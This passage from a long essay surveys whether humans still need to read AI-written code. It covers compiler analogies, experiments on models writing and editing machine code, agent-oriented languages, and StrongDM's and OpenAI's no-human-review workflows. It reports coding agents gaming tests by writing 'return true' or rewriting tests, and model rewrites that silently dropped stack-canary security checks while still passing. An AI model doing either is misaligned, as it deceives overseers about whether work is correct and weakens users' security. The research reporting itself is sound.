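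Without a standard, it is also easy to mistake a plausible change for a correct one. Sultanik maintains Vendetect, a tool that finds code copied from one project into another. One developer asked Claude for help when the tool crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, rewrote it, and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. Sultanik, who had written the original function months earlier, found the explanation plausible. The change stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which macOS by default treats as the same name. The absence of a crash had been taken as a sign that the tool worked. Sultanik advises people to treat a model's code like that of a junior developer who has never seen the project, and to review all of it. In this case, though, he found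 the fault when he ran the program and its tests, after the written explanation had half convinced him.

### "Do you review your compiler's output?"

People who expect code reading to fade away often reply that programmers stopped reading compiled code as compilers got better, and that the same could happen with AI-written code. In *LLMs are compilers*, Vivek Haldar describes a language model as a compiler from English to a programming language and expects its reliability to catch up eventually. He adds in a follow-up, *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, that engineers have always built dependable systems from undependable parts.

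The reply holds even if models never become perfect. In *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025), Lee Pike wants anything that replaces a compiler to make fewer than one error in a billion. GitHub, which hosts software projects, ran about 15,000 build jobs an hour in 2023, so a translator that was right 99.9 percent of the time would spoil about 15 an hour. But programmers began to trust compilers long before anyone could show that they met Pike's standard. Models are also improving quickly. On the 16-answer measure that Kelly and colleagues used, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74 percent.

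Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, accepts that compilers have bugs but sees the real difference from language models in how those bugs can be fixed. A compiler's developers can find the faulty lines, repair them, and add a test that keeps the bug from coming back. Nobody can yet do this with the billions of learned numbers inside a language model. A team can repair a program the model wrote and keep a test for it, but this doesn't change the model, which may make the same mistake in the next program.

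A more basic problem is how to define reliability for software built from a plain-language request. A compiler's reliability is the share of its translations that preserve the meaning of the source, and anyone can count the failures. Benchmarks for language models allow a similar count because they include the right answers. The shop owner's request comes with no right answer, so someone has to decide what the correct program would have been before an error rate means anything. Haldar's comparisons run into this problem. One is with garbage collection, in which a running program clears memory it no longer needs. It does so at unpredictable times, but the language requires the program's results to stay the same. A model's choice between `>` and `>=` changes the results. Haldar's remedies are detailed specifications, tests and feedback from people, all of which are ways for a person to define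 what the correct program is.

The reply has a good answer to this. Shop owners have hired human programmers for decades, with requests just as vague, and hardly any of them read the code. They answered the programmer's questions, tried out the result, and called when something went wrong. If that was reasonable, a missing definition cannot by itself make reading the code necessary. It means the person who wanted the program has to be involved somewhere, and a model could involve them by asking good questions, without showing them any code. Sultanik partly concedes this when he says that a model's error rate should ideally be lower than a human's, though he thought it was not yet close to that.

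Even then, people might still have something to read. Tomassetti wants them to review a short, precise description in a language designed for the subject, from which an ordinary generator would produce the code. Loukides expects people to develop stylized dialects of English with fewer double meanings. In such a dialect, the shop's rule might be written as "10 percent off if the total before shipping is strictly greater than 100". Somebody would still have to read and agree to that sentence, which is not much easier to read than `total > 100`.

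## The view that AI will write machine code directly

Once the owner has agreed to a precise sentence, a model could in principle translate it directly into machine code. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, predicted in 2026 that this would become normal by the end of the year.

### The prediction and its outcome

NDTV quotes Musk as saying that people would stop bothering with code because the "AI just creates the binary directly", and that this would be "a much more efficient binary than can be done by any compiler". He called traditional coding an intermediate step that would probably become unnecessary by the end of the year.

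Accounts differ on where he said it. NDTV mentions only a conference, as does Moadel's *Elon Musk* (2026), which took the quote from a clip circulating on X in June. The engrlog newsletter's *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* (2026) cites a Reuters report that places it at an xAI all-staff meeting. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates such a meeting, which Musk made public on X, to February 11, so that is probably the occasion. He returned to the idea in August, saying that source code would soon be like assembly language and that the next step was to get rid of it, according to Sina Finance's *马斯克：源代码即将变得和汇编语言一样* (2026).

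By early December there was no sign that xAI had released a product that does this. In May it introduced its first coding agent, Grok Build. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) describes the agent as an attempt to catch up. In August Musk's rocket company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, relays a report that Musk told Cursor's staff xAI had "fallen behind". One website, llmtobinary, does roughly what Musk described. A visitor asks for a program and an AI writes it byte by byte, without source code or a compiler, but the bytes run only on a virtual chip that the site's makers designed for AI to program.

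The prediction will almost certainly not come true on time. The idea could still be sound, and there is a better case for it than Musk gives in his short remarks.

### The case for skipping source code

If programming languages exist only to help people, a model gains nothing by using them and may lose information. A compiler translates in stages and loses some information at each one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, argue that a model could avoid this loss by translating a program into the processor's instructions in one step. The model could also adapt to a new kind of processor, for which engineers now have to write a new part of the compiler.

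A compiler also works by fixed rules, which have to be safe for every program and finish quickly, so they aren't guaranteed to find the fastest version of a particular program. Superoptimization is the search for that version among all the programs that do the same thing. In an example from *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a C function uses a loop to count the 1s in a binary number. GCC kept the loop at its highest regular optimization level, but Claude Opus 4 replaced it with `popcnt`, a single instruction that many processors have for this purpose.

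Finally, a compiler has only the source code to work from, so it has to preserve the discount program's behavior for every total the language allows, including negative totals and totals in the billions. A model given the shop's price list and the exact processor its server uses could leave out any code that this information makes unnecessary. This may be what Musk meant by asking for the best binary "for this particular outcome".

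### Models as compilers

Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models can replace a compiler. They asked four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) to translate 20 short C routines, for jobs such as multiplying matrices or resizing an image, into assembly code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, producing correct code in 28 percent of attempts for x86 processors and 35 percent for ARM processors, whose instructions are simpler. Most failures were easy to notice because the models used instructions or registers that do not exist, so the code could not be turned into a program. Of about 18,000 errors, only 622 came from programs that ran but gave wrong results.

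Fang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-NeuComBack*, gave models an easier starting point, the intermediate code that LLVM produces after analyzing the source. The models had to turn 151 programs with complicated loops into x86 assembly, with up to two rounds of debugging. GPT-4o translated 3 correctly and DeepSeek-R1 translated 69, of which 33 ran faster than the code from LLVM's own C compiler, Clang, at its -O3 setting. The researchers then had DeepSeek-R1 write advice for itself based on records of its earlier debugging. On 25 programs that it had not practiced on, this raised the number of correct translations from 11 to 16, and after further rounds of optimization, 14 of the 16 ran faster than Clang's versions. One of those 14 searches a list for the first number that meets a condition, and it checks four numbers at once, while Clang's version checks them one at a time.

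These results support half of Musk's claim. Models can beat a good compiler on speed for some programs, but even the better of these models failed on a large share of the programs, which would be unacceptable in a compiler.

### Models that improve a compiler's output

Wei and colleagues gave 23 models C programs, along with the assembly code that GCC had produced from them at -O3, and asked for faster assembly. The 200 test programs averaged 133 lines of assembly, and each had about nine tests that the models could not see. If a rewrite failed a test or ran slower than GCC's version, the researchers counted its speedup as 1, since anyone could keep GCC's version instead. Claude Opus 4 had the highest average speedup, 1.43, although only 51.5 percent of its rewrites passed every test. For GPT-5, the pass rate was 6 percent.

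They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by rewarding only rewrites that passed all the tests, with larger rewards for faster ones. The share that passed rose from 61.4 to 95 percent, and the average speedup rose from 1.10 to 1.46 times. Picking the best of eight attempts raised the speedup to 1.93 times. With this training, the small model did better than much larger ones without it, so the poor results of general models are probably due more to what they were trained on than to the limits of what is possible.

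When the researchers gave the trained model only the C program, without GCC's assembly, it produced no programs that compiled. They concluded that current models can build on a compiler's output but cannot replace the compiler.

The other reason is that some of the rewrites left out a security check. GCC's output often includes a stack canary, a value that a function places next to its data and checks before it finishes. If the value has changed, something, possibly an attacker, has overwritten memory it should not have touched. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4's successful rewrites removed this protection. Removing it saves a little time and doesn't change the outputs that ordinary tests compare, so the rewrites still passed. The researchers could not tell how much of the speedup came from this or any other single change.

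### Writing and editing without a compiler

None of these experiments began with a request in English. *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) came closer. It tested models on five puzzle games in which players write programs for odd, very limited machines. One machine has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. Everything else, including addition, has to be built from that. The models received the machine's rules and a description of the task, then had up to five attempts with error messages in between. The best of 14 models, Gemma 4 31B, solved 23 of the 92 tasks on its first attempt and 56 within five. No model solved any task in the game that involves drawing pictures by writing to memory. All 14 were small models with published weights, much weaker than the strongest available, and few are likely to have seen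 much code for these machines in training.

The strongest result so far comes from *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a November paper that tested whether six models could edit small ARM programs directly. Each program was about 1,500 bytes, written out as zeros and ones, and came with a short request to change what it does. The models had no tools and one attempt. They answered with the bits to replace, and hidden tests then ran the edited file. Across 100 tasks, the information the models received about the source code ranged from none to the exact change a programmer would have made.

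Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 491 of 500 runs in which it saw only the bits and any source information that came with them. With no source information, it succeeded in 94 of 100. It got every task right in the group that made the shop owner's correction, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal", which alters a single byte in these files. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 238 of 500 runs, and in 490 when the prompt also included a disassembler's listing of the instructions. The other four models stayed below 40 percent even with the listing.

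Language models can now make small edits to machine code correctly, although engrlog wrote in its reply to Musk that they cannot produce correct binary output. But these were edits to programs that a compiler had already produced, and two conditions made them easier. Every instruction on these processors is four bytes long, so replacing one does not shift the others, and in most tasks that needed new code, the compiler had left unused space right after the function. None of these experiments tested whether a model can write a large program in machine code from scratch.

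### How small errors add up

A common objection is that a long program leaves too many chances for a mistake. If a model gets each instruction right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that all *n* instructions are right is

pⁿ.

If an AI gets each instruction right 99.99 percent of the time, a program of 1,000 instructions has about a 90 percent chance of being entirely correct. For a program of 100,000 instructions, which is shorter than many ordinary programs, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

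The weak point in this argument is its assumption that errors occur independently. A 100,000-instruction program would contain ten wrong instructions on average. If these always came in bunches of 100, about one program in ten would contain a bunch and the rest would have no errors, with the same accuracy per instruction.

Real errors do bunch together. Claude Opus 5.5 failed in only 11 of its 1,000 runs with and without the listing, and eight of those failures were the same mistake. In these tasks, a program that rejects numbers above, say, 65 must start rejecting numbers below 16 as well. A compiler combines both checks into one comparison. The compiled program subtracts 16 and checks whether the result, read as a number that cannot be negative, is greater than 49. For an input of 10, the subtraction gives −6, but its bits are read as a huge number, so the program rejects the input. Claude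 wrote the subtraction and the new comparison but kept the original instruction, which differs from the correct one by one bit and reads the result as an ordinary signed number. Since −6 is not greater than 49, the program accepts 10. Chacón Sartori sent the same ten prompts five more times each. Counting the original runs, 43 of 60 attempts failed, and all 43 contained this mistake.

Agents can also test what they write and try again, which improves the odds even more. Suppose an agent builds the 100,000 instructions as 100 pieces of 1,000 and tests each piece separately. Each attempt at a piece succeeds about 90 percent of the time, so the agent needs about 110 attempts, provided that the tests catch every bad piece and the good ones fit together. Without the tests, the chance of getting all 100 pieces right would still be 1 in 22,000.

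Retries help less than this suggests because errors are concentrated on certain tasks. Gemma 4 solved a quarter of the puzzle tasks on its first attempt. If every attempt had the same one-in-four chance of solving any task, five attempts would have solved about 76 percent of them. The model solved only 61 percent, even though it was shown its errors, presumably because some tasks were beyond its ability. The kind of feedback matters too. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), access to a compiler raised Llama 3.3's compilation rate to 99.9 percent, but a program that compiles may still not do what the task requires.

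Error rates alone do not rule out programs written directly in machine code, but source code is easier for a model to write correctly. The test programs that Wei and colleagues used averaged 22 lines in C and 133 in assembly. If a model makes about as many mistakes per line in either form, the C version would have about a sixth as many mistakes, and the compiler seldom adds any.

Having a model write source code and then compiling it is also cheaper than having the model write machine code directly. As quoted by engrlog, Glauber Costa, the founder of the database company Turso, points out that models use tokens while compiling uses only processor time. At two tokens per byte and $25 per million tokens, the price engrlog gives for a leading model in early 2026, writing out a ten-megabyte program would cost about $500. By engrlog's estimate, compiling the whole Linux kernel costs less than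 a dollar. Small edits cost much less than writing out a whole program, about six cents for each successful one by Claude Opus 5.5.

Costa adds that an AI that compiled better than today's compilers would write a new compiler and use it from then on. This is a strong argument against having a model translate every program afresh, since the model could build whatever it has learned about translation in general into a compiler once. The argument is weaker against using a model to search for the fastest version of one heavily used program, because what the model finds may not apply to any other program.

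### Whether binaries would end inspection

GRYOnline.pl's *„Pozbyć się kodu źródłowego” to według Elona Muska kolejny krok AI* reported that critics of Musk's August remark feared that knowledge of how programs work would disappear and that controlling AI would become impossible. engrlog argues that nobody could review or audit a program that exists only as a binary. But security analysts already review binaries, though slowly, and AI is making this easier.

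A decompiler is meant to turn machine code back into source code. According to *LLMs as Idiomatic Decompilers* (2026), LLM4Decompile, a language model trained for this, produced C code that could be run again in over 60 percent of cases on some benchmarks. Most of those were simple functions, and such models struggle with optimized code. *Decaf* (2026) improved the results by generating many candidates, checking them with a compiler and ranking them. The ranking model performed worse on code from Clang, a compiler not included in its training. Machine code that an AI had written without any compiler might differ even more from the training data, especially if the AI had optimized it heavily.

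General-purpose models may not need a decompiler for small programs. Claude Opus 5.5 had to find the few relevant instructions among about 12,000 zeros and ones to make its edits, and none of its failures came from changing the wrong place. But the request specified what to look for. Someone checking for a hidden back door does not know what it looks like, or whether there is one, and has to search a program that may be thousands of times larger. Success at requested edits is therefore only weak evidence that AI could find planted faults.

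People who decompile the binary to review it would be reading a reconstruction, with names such as `total` that the decompiler had made up. A mistake in the reconstruction could hide the fault they were looking for. The reconstructed source and the binary should behave identically, so reviewers can check for such mistakes by compiling the source and comparing its behavior with the binary's on many inputs.

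### Optimizing a program and creating one

That comparison is possible because the binary already exists and its behavior is fixed. The same is true of the experiments on speed. Wei and colleagues took their C programs from a collection of programming contest entries, many of which did not solve the contest problem. They ran each program and recorded its outputs as the right answers, so a rewrite was correct if it did what the original did, mistakes included. In the editing tasks, the expected outputs came from a version of the program that Chacón Sartori's scripts had already changed in C and compiled.

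With a fixed original, a model can try thousands of strange rewrites and keep the fastest one that still matches the original's outputs in tests. Passing tests is weaker evidence than the proofs of equivalence that exist for some compiler output. Wei and colleagues relied on tests because the available tools for proving two assembly programs equivalent could not handle their programs' loops and jumps. As the missing canaries show, the original may also contain protections that do not affect its outputs in ordinary tests, and someone would have to list these separately. Engineers can work on these problems, and in the meantime they can always go back to the compiler's version.

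With a request in English, there is no original program to compare against, so no amount of search would show whether the shop's binary should give the discount at exactly 100. Musk's description includes both getting a program from a desired outcome and making it as efficient as possible, but the evidence for beating compilers concerns only efficiency.

The most plausible use of direct machine code is therefore at the end of the process. A model would write the discount rule in source code, a compiler would translate it, and a model would then look for faster versions of the few parts that take up most of the running time. The team would have to keep the source code to test each faster version against it.

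## The view that source code would stay even if nobody read it

A team can test a faster binary against its source code without anyone reading that code. Mark Seemann thinks source code has many other uses that don't require a reader. In *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*, he imagines a language model writing an important program whose code nobody will look at. The model could deliver it as machine code, as C, or in a language like Idris, which has an unusually strict type checker. Seemann picked Idris partly because very few people can read it, so readability can't be the reason to prefer it. He would still trust a program in a strict language more than one in C, where small mistakes with memory can let attackers in. He argues that even someone who accepts tests as proof that a program works will find it much harder to be sure that it is secure.

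### What source code does for a machine

Portability, the first benefit Seemann names, also keeps the versions of a program consistent. If the shop had the discount rule only as machine code, a model would have to write the rule separately for the server and for a phone. Because the model's output varies, the two versions might treat an order of exactly 100 differently. Versions compiled from one C file behave the same, apart from rare compiler bugs.

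A programmer can also usually change one part of the source code without having to change others. Suppose the owner wants to record every order that gets no discount. In the machine code, the programmer would have to insert a five-byte call to the recording function before the C3 and change the jump length after 7F from 01 to 06, along with the length of any other jump that crosses the new instruction. In Python, the programmer adds one line, and the compiler recalculates all the jump lengths.

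A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and source code takes up less of it than assembly does. In the speed experiments with GCC's output, the same programs took about six times as many lines in assembly as in C. For a large program even the source doesn't fit, so an agent loads a few files and finds the rest by searching for names, which it can't do in a binary without names. In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026) reports from his own use that agents do best when they can understand one part of a program without loading the others. He praises the language Go because a name from another part of the program usually starts with that part's name, which makes it easy to trace.

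The software that a new program works with is often built to take source code too. Websites send browsers JavaScript as text, although browsers also accept WebAssembly, a portable binary format. Most programs rely on libraries, collections of existing code for common jobs, and a Python library is easiest to use from Python. Ronacher thinks libraries matter less now that agents can recreate them in another language. He had an agent rewrite a network driver in JavaScript because that was easier than connecting to the existing Rust, C and Go versions.

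Most of these reasons call for a layer above machine code, but that layer needn't be text. Bytecode, for example, can also run on many processors. In a comment on a later essay on Seemann's blog, blog.ploeh.dk, a reader suggested keeping only bytecode and using a good decompiler whenever someone wants text. Seemann replied that programs depend on rules that the programming language can't express, and that even models will have to write these down as documentation. In the shop, one such rule might be that `total` never includes shipping. Seemann said a bytecode format would have to preserve this documentation, and asked, "then, why not keep the source code around?"

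### When agents avoid a low-level language

An experiment with Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward programming language, suggests how much this structure helps a model. Brainfuck has no names or functions, just eight one-character commands that mostly move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave coding agents 80 short problems to solve in it. The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck instead of writing it directly, although nobody had suggested this.

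Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 of the 80 problems this way, and GPT-5.4 solved 79. When the researchers forbade such generators, they solved only 27 and 29. An agent writing Brainfuck directly had to keep track of every memory cell's position through every edit, whereas in Python it could name a cell and reuse arithmetic that worked. Length wasn't the main obstacle. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed the hidden tests, then wrote a generator whose 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck passed them all.

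These agents had in effect built a small compiler. They were also far better at Python than Brainfuck, which may explain part of the difference. But skill in Python was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 problems. It still solved 12 when given written advice to use a generator, but solved 64 when given a small library of Python building blocks.

### How much the language matters

Models are trained on much more code in some languages than in others. The deduplicated version of The Stack v2, a public collection of source code for training models, holds about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java but only 12 of Rust. Machine code is presumably rarer still in most training data. This advantage of source code is probably the easiest to remove, since a compiler can turn existing source into as much machine code as anyone wants to train on.

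*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of programming language by giving 24 models the same contest problems in 12 languages, without letting them revise their answers. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved 74.0 percent in Python, 75.8 percent in C++ and 47.7 percent in Rust. GPT-OSS-120B solved 71.1 percent in Python and 70.5 percent in Rust, but only 54.1 percent in Scala. Rust is therefore not inherently too hard for models, and the gap between languages depends a good deal on how a model was made.

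Such comparisons must use the same problems in every language. In *AutoCodeBench* (2025), o4-mini scored 73.8 percent in Elixir and 63.1 percent in Python, a much more common language. The benchmark has different problems for each language, so the Elixir ones may have been easier.

Agents that can run their programs and try again close most of the accuracy gap between languages, but they use more tokens in some languages than in others. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) gave five models 100 problems with all the tests visible. Accuracy was similar across Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, except that the small model Gemma 4 did much worse in OCaml. On the same problem, OCaml took between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many tokens as Python. Ninety-two percent of Gemma's failed OCaml versions did not compile. On one problem, it alternated between the same broken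 versions until it identified its mistake in OCaml, and then its original method passed every test.

Models have more trouble with a language that barely appears in their training data. *CangjieBench* (2026) tested models on Cangjie, a general-purpose language with little public code. Kimi-K2 solved only 15 to 17 percent of the tasks when it answered directly. Working as an agent helped, but with another model, Qwen3-Coder, one agent setup used more than 220 times as many tokens as a direct answer, nearly all of them to read documentation and earlier steps.

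### Whether a compiler's checks help a model

A strict compiler can reject mistakes that tests might miss. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Rust function that keeps a reference to a message's header, deletes the header, and then uses the reference to check whether the message is marked "HIGH". By then, other text would have moved into the header's place. Rust's compiler rejects the program and points to the conflict. A C compiler would accept a similar program, which would then search the wrong text for "HIGH".

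The researchers tested seven models on translating C libraries into Rust and on using Rust libraries that had recently changed. On average, 65.9 percent of the models' programs failed to compile. When the models received the compiler's messages and could retry up to 15 or 20 times, this fell to 20.7 percent. More programs also worked. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's share of correct programs rose from 32 to 61 percent for the translations and from 43 to 85 percent for the changed libraries.

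Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues then had the compiler check programs while the models were still generating them. Their tool fills the unfinished parts with placeholders so that Rust's ordinary compiler can process the rest. It reported errors a median of 3 lines after they occurred, compared with 89 lines for a check at the end of the file. The share of programs that failed to compile fell to 13.1 percent. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes an even earlier check, which blocks any token that would make the program impossible to complete under the type rules. This improved the code of models with 2 to 34 billion parameters.

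In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in Idris, the language in Seemann's thought experiment. The model solved 22 at first, compared with 45 of 50 in Python. After up to 20 rounds of compiler messages and failed tests, it had solved 54. On the difficult exercises, most rounds went into getting the program to compile, and it needed few corrections after that. GPT-5 therefore needed many attempts to satisfy the strict type system, but it could still use the language.

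It is less clear how much the messages themselves contribute, because the models that received them usually had more attempts. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, access to a compiler raised the share of programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, but models with a compiler had five attempts and the others had one. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) compared kinds of feedback on Java programs that did not compile. Models repaired the program in 94 percent of cases when they received the compiler's own messages and in 92 percent when they received much simpler feedback.

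*Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026) found a larger effect in PyOPL, a specialized language for optimization problems. Giving the model the line number of an error made almost no difference, while the full message helped markedly. The results probably differ because models handle Java well enough to find a mistake once told there is one. If so, good error messages help most in languages that models handle poorly.

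Strict checking also takes time and money, even when an agent writes the code. Willison (2026), a programmer with more than 25 years' experience, used to avoid declaring types because it slowed him down, but finds them much more attractive now that an agent does that work. Endoh, however, found added expense and delay in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*. He had Claude Opus 4.6 write and then extend a small version of Git, a tool that tracks changes to files, 20 times in each of 15 setups. Runs in Ruby, Python and JavaScript, which don't require declared types, cost $0.36 to $0.39 each, compared with $0.54 in Rust and $0.74 in Haskell. Adding a strict type checker to Python made the work 1.6 to 1.7 times slower.

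Only 3 of the 600 phases failed their tests, two in Rust and one in Haskell. With so few failures, the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from types. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, and Endoh, who helps develop Ruby, agrees that types may help in larger ones. His results do show that stricter languages are not always better for agents.

### Code arranged for an agent

A team at OpenAI has built a product on these principles. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line of the product over five months. People could review the changes but didn't have to. The team still kept source code and organized it "first for Codex's legibility".

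At first the engineers put all their instructions to the agent into one big file. This failed because the file left less room in the context for the task and the code, and parts of it soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. They also had to record decisions from chat threads in the codebase, since Codex couldn't access them anywhere else.

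The team divided each area of the product into fixed layers and allowed code to depend on other layers in one direction only. Automatic checks enforce this, and the engineers put instructions for the agent on fixing the problem in the error messages. They preferred "boring" technologies, partly because these are well represented in training data. Codex copied bad patterns that were already in the code, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. Later the team wrote its standards into the codebase and had agents check regularly for violations.

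This case shows that a team can keep source code after it stops requiring people to review it. It also shows that engineers who design for an agent may make much the same choices as engineers who design for people, such as clear boundaries and up-to-date documentation. It can't show that the agent needed them, because the team had no second version to compare. The team also didn't try machine code, which was hardly a realistic option for an agent trained largely on source code. The engineers could open any file, and Lopopolo gives no figures for how often they did. OpenAI sells Codex, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Five months is also a short time for software, and Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such a codebase stays coherent over years.

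### Languages designed for agents

If people stop reading code, languages designed for people may no longer be the best choice. Seemann, in a July 2026 post on blog.ploeh.dk, imagines a language called LLaMe that suits only models. He doubts that human experience would help much in writing it well. For example, programmers avoid duplicated code because people miss some of the copies when they make a change, but a model might reliably find them all. Models would have to learn from their own experience what good LLaMe code looks like.

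A reader named Marlemie raised a more basic doubt about where the training data would come from, since people wouldn't write LLaMe by hand and code translated from another language might not use it well. Seemann conceded that this could rule the language out, in which case models would keep writing languages like Python. But he expected that a model could already write small programs from a formal definition of a language and might write larger ones in a few years even without training data, though he called this mostly idle speculation.

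VeraBench provides a little evidence on this. It tests six models on 50 problems in Vera, a language designed for models to write, after giving them a description of the language in the prompt. Kimi K2.5 got every program right in Vera and 86 percent in Python. The other five did better in Python, including Claude Opus 4, which scored 96 percent in Python and 88 percent in Vera, and GPT-4o, which scored 93 percent in Python and 78 percent in Vera. The Vera scores are good for a language that the models had to learn from a prompt, and they support Seemann's guess about small programs. They don't yet show that a language made for models gives better results than Python.

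The results for Zero, a language the web company Vercel introduced in May 2026, are more mixed. InfoQ's *Vercel Labs Ships Zero* (2026) explains that Zero's compiler reports errors with fixed codes and can propose a repair plan for an agent to accept, edit or reject. Any function that reaches the network or the file system has to declare that it does. In the first run of the agentlang index, a benchmark built around Zero, every model scored 0 percent in Zero and between 70 and 95 percent in TypeScript, Rust, Go and Python. But *Vercel Labs Builds a Programming Language Designed for AI Agents* reports that a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used Zero and passed 98.7 percent of its tests after about 22 hours. Nobody can tell whether Zero helped without comparing this to the same rewrite in another language.

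Zero's later design matters more for the future of source code than either result. Since version 0.3.0, its compiler has taken as input a binary graph that records a program's parts and how they connect. Agents change the graph through commands, and the text files are versions of it for people to read. A compiler still checks and translates the graph, which is neither machine code nor source code in the usual sense.

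Other designers want people to be able to read the code. Aver is designed for AI to write code that people can inspect and test. NanoLang, which Willison describes in *jordanhubbard/nanolang* (2026), requires tests for every program, translates to C, and is meant to be easy for people to read and for models to generate.

### What the survival of source code is evidence for

If these reasons hold, the fact that AI still writes source code says little about whether people need to read it. Let R be the claim that people need to read AI-written code, and S the observation that AI still writes source code. Bayes' rule gives the odds of R after observing S:

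P(R | S) / P(not R | S) = [P(S | R) / P(S | not R)] × [P(R) / P(not R)].

The survival of source code is strong evidence that people need to read it only if it would probably have disappeared without readers. Suppose instead that source code had a 95 percent chance of surviving if people needed to read it, and a 90 percent chance if they didn't. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50 percent chance that people need to read it should then raise that to about 51 percent. These numbers are invented, but any two similar probabilities give much the same result.

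Even if source code stays because it is useful to machines, people still have reason to read it, since it may contain faults that only a person would notice. It could also become harder for people to read. Lopopolo says that Codex's code doesn't always match human preferences, and that this is fine as long as the code is correct, maintainable and legible to later runs of the agent. A team that stops reading such code for a few years may find it hard to start again. Seemann worries about an extreme case, in which models get stuck on problems in their own code and people no longer understand the code well enough to fix them.

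## The view that tests and AI reviewers can replace human reading

A team could keep source code because machines need it but stop reading it, as long as something else catches the faults that readers catch now. Mark Seemann, who has come to take this possibility seriously, recalls in *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026) that he first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then reminded himself that even careful reviewers miss some errors. He argues that the new process, like self-driving cars, doesn't have to be perfect, only better than what it replaces, though he doesn't claim that it already is.

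Applying this standard requires knowing how often serious faults get through with and without human readers. Teams that ship code without reading it have so far published much more about their methods than about the faults in their code.

### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

In July 2025 the security company StrongDM set up a three-person AI team to see how far it could get without writing any code by hand. By February 2026 the team also had a rule against people reviewing code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how this "software factory" works. McCarthy co-founded StrongDM and was its chief technology officer at the time.

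The agents didn't get far until the team added tests, and then some agents began to cheat. They wrote `return true`, which makes a piece of code return "yes" for any input. Suppose one of the shop's tests checks that an order of 150 qualifies for the discount. Code that returns "yes" for every order passes. Satisfying a check without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. A second test with an order of 50 would catch this, but an agent that can edit the tests can rewrite that one to match its code.

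StrongDM therefore moved to scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish. For example, a new employee asks for access to a document and receives it once a manager agrees. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase so that the agent writing the program can't see or change them. Researchers who train models similarly hold back some of their data so they can test a model on examples it hasn't seen.

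Simulated users then work through the scenarios, and a language model judges the results. StrongDM's own products contain language models that may act differently each time, so a single pass or fail says little. The team instead estimates what it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed.

If 2,940 of 3,000 runs looked satisfactory, the score would be 98 percent.

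The software manages people's permissions in services such as Slack and Google Drive. Running thousands of scenarios an hour against the real services would exceed their usage limits and set off their abuse detection, and some failures would be too dangerous to try. So the team had agents build working copies of six services. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. The copies had to work with the official client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to the real service. This is a good check, but it covers only what those libraries do. If a copy handled some rare permission differently from the real Slack, StrongDM's software could pass every scenario and still fail in use.

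McCarthy gives no figures for bugs, security flaws or user complaints, and he doesn't compare the factory with a team that reviews its code. Willison saw working demonstrations when he visited in October 2025, and was struck that anyone would build security software this way. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer, or about $20,000 a month, and Willison finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

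StrongDM also published its coding agent, Attractor, as three specification files with no code. Users are supposed to have their own agents write the program. Each user then gets a different program, so StrongDM's experience with its own version is weak evidence of how well theirs will work.

Later accounts add little about how well the factory worked. StrongDM's March *Weather Report* (2026) covers which models the factory runs and what each one does. McCarthy has since founded Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to the conference site Sched. He evidently still believes in the idea, but founding a company doesn't show how many faults got through or who is responsible for them. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that existing regulation isn't ready for the question of responsibility.

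### OpenAI's review loop

The OpenAI team whose product Codex wrote in full still let people review changes, but gave nearly all of that work to agents. Lopopolo describes what happens after an engineer types a request:

1. Codex writes the change and reviews it.
2. It asks other agents for reviews, some of them running on the engineer's computer and some in the cloud.
3. It answers their comments, revises the change and repeats this until all the agent reviewers are satisfied.
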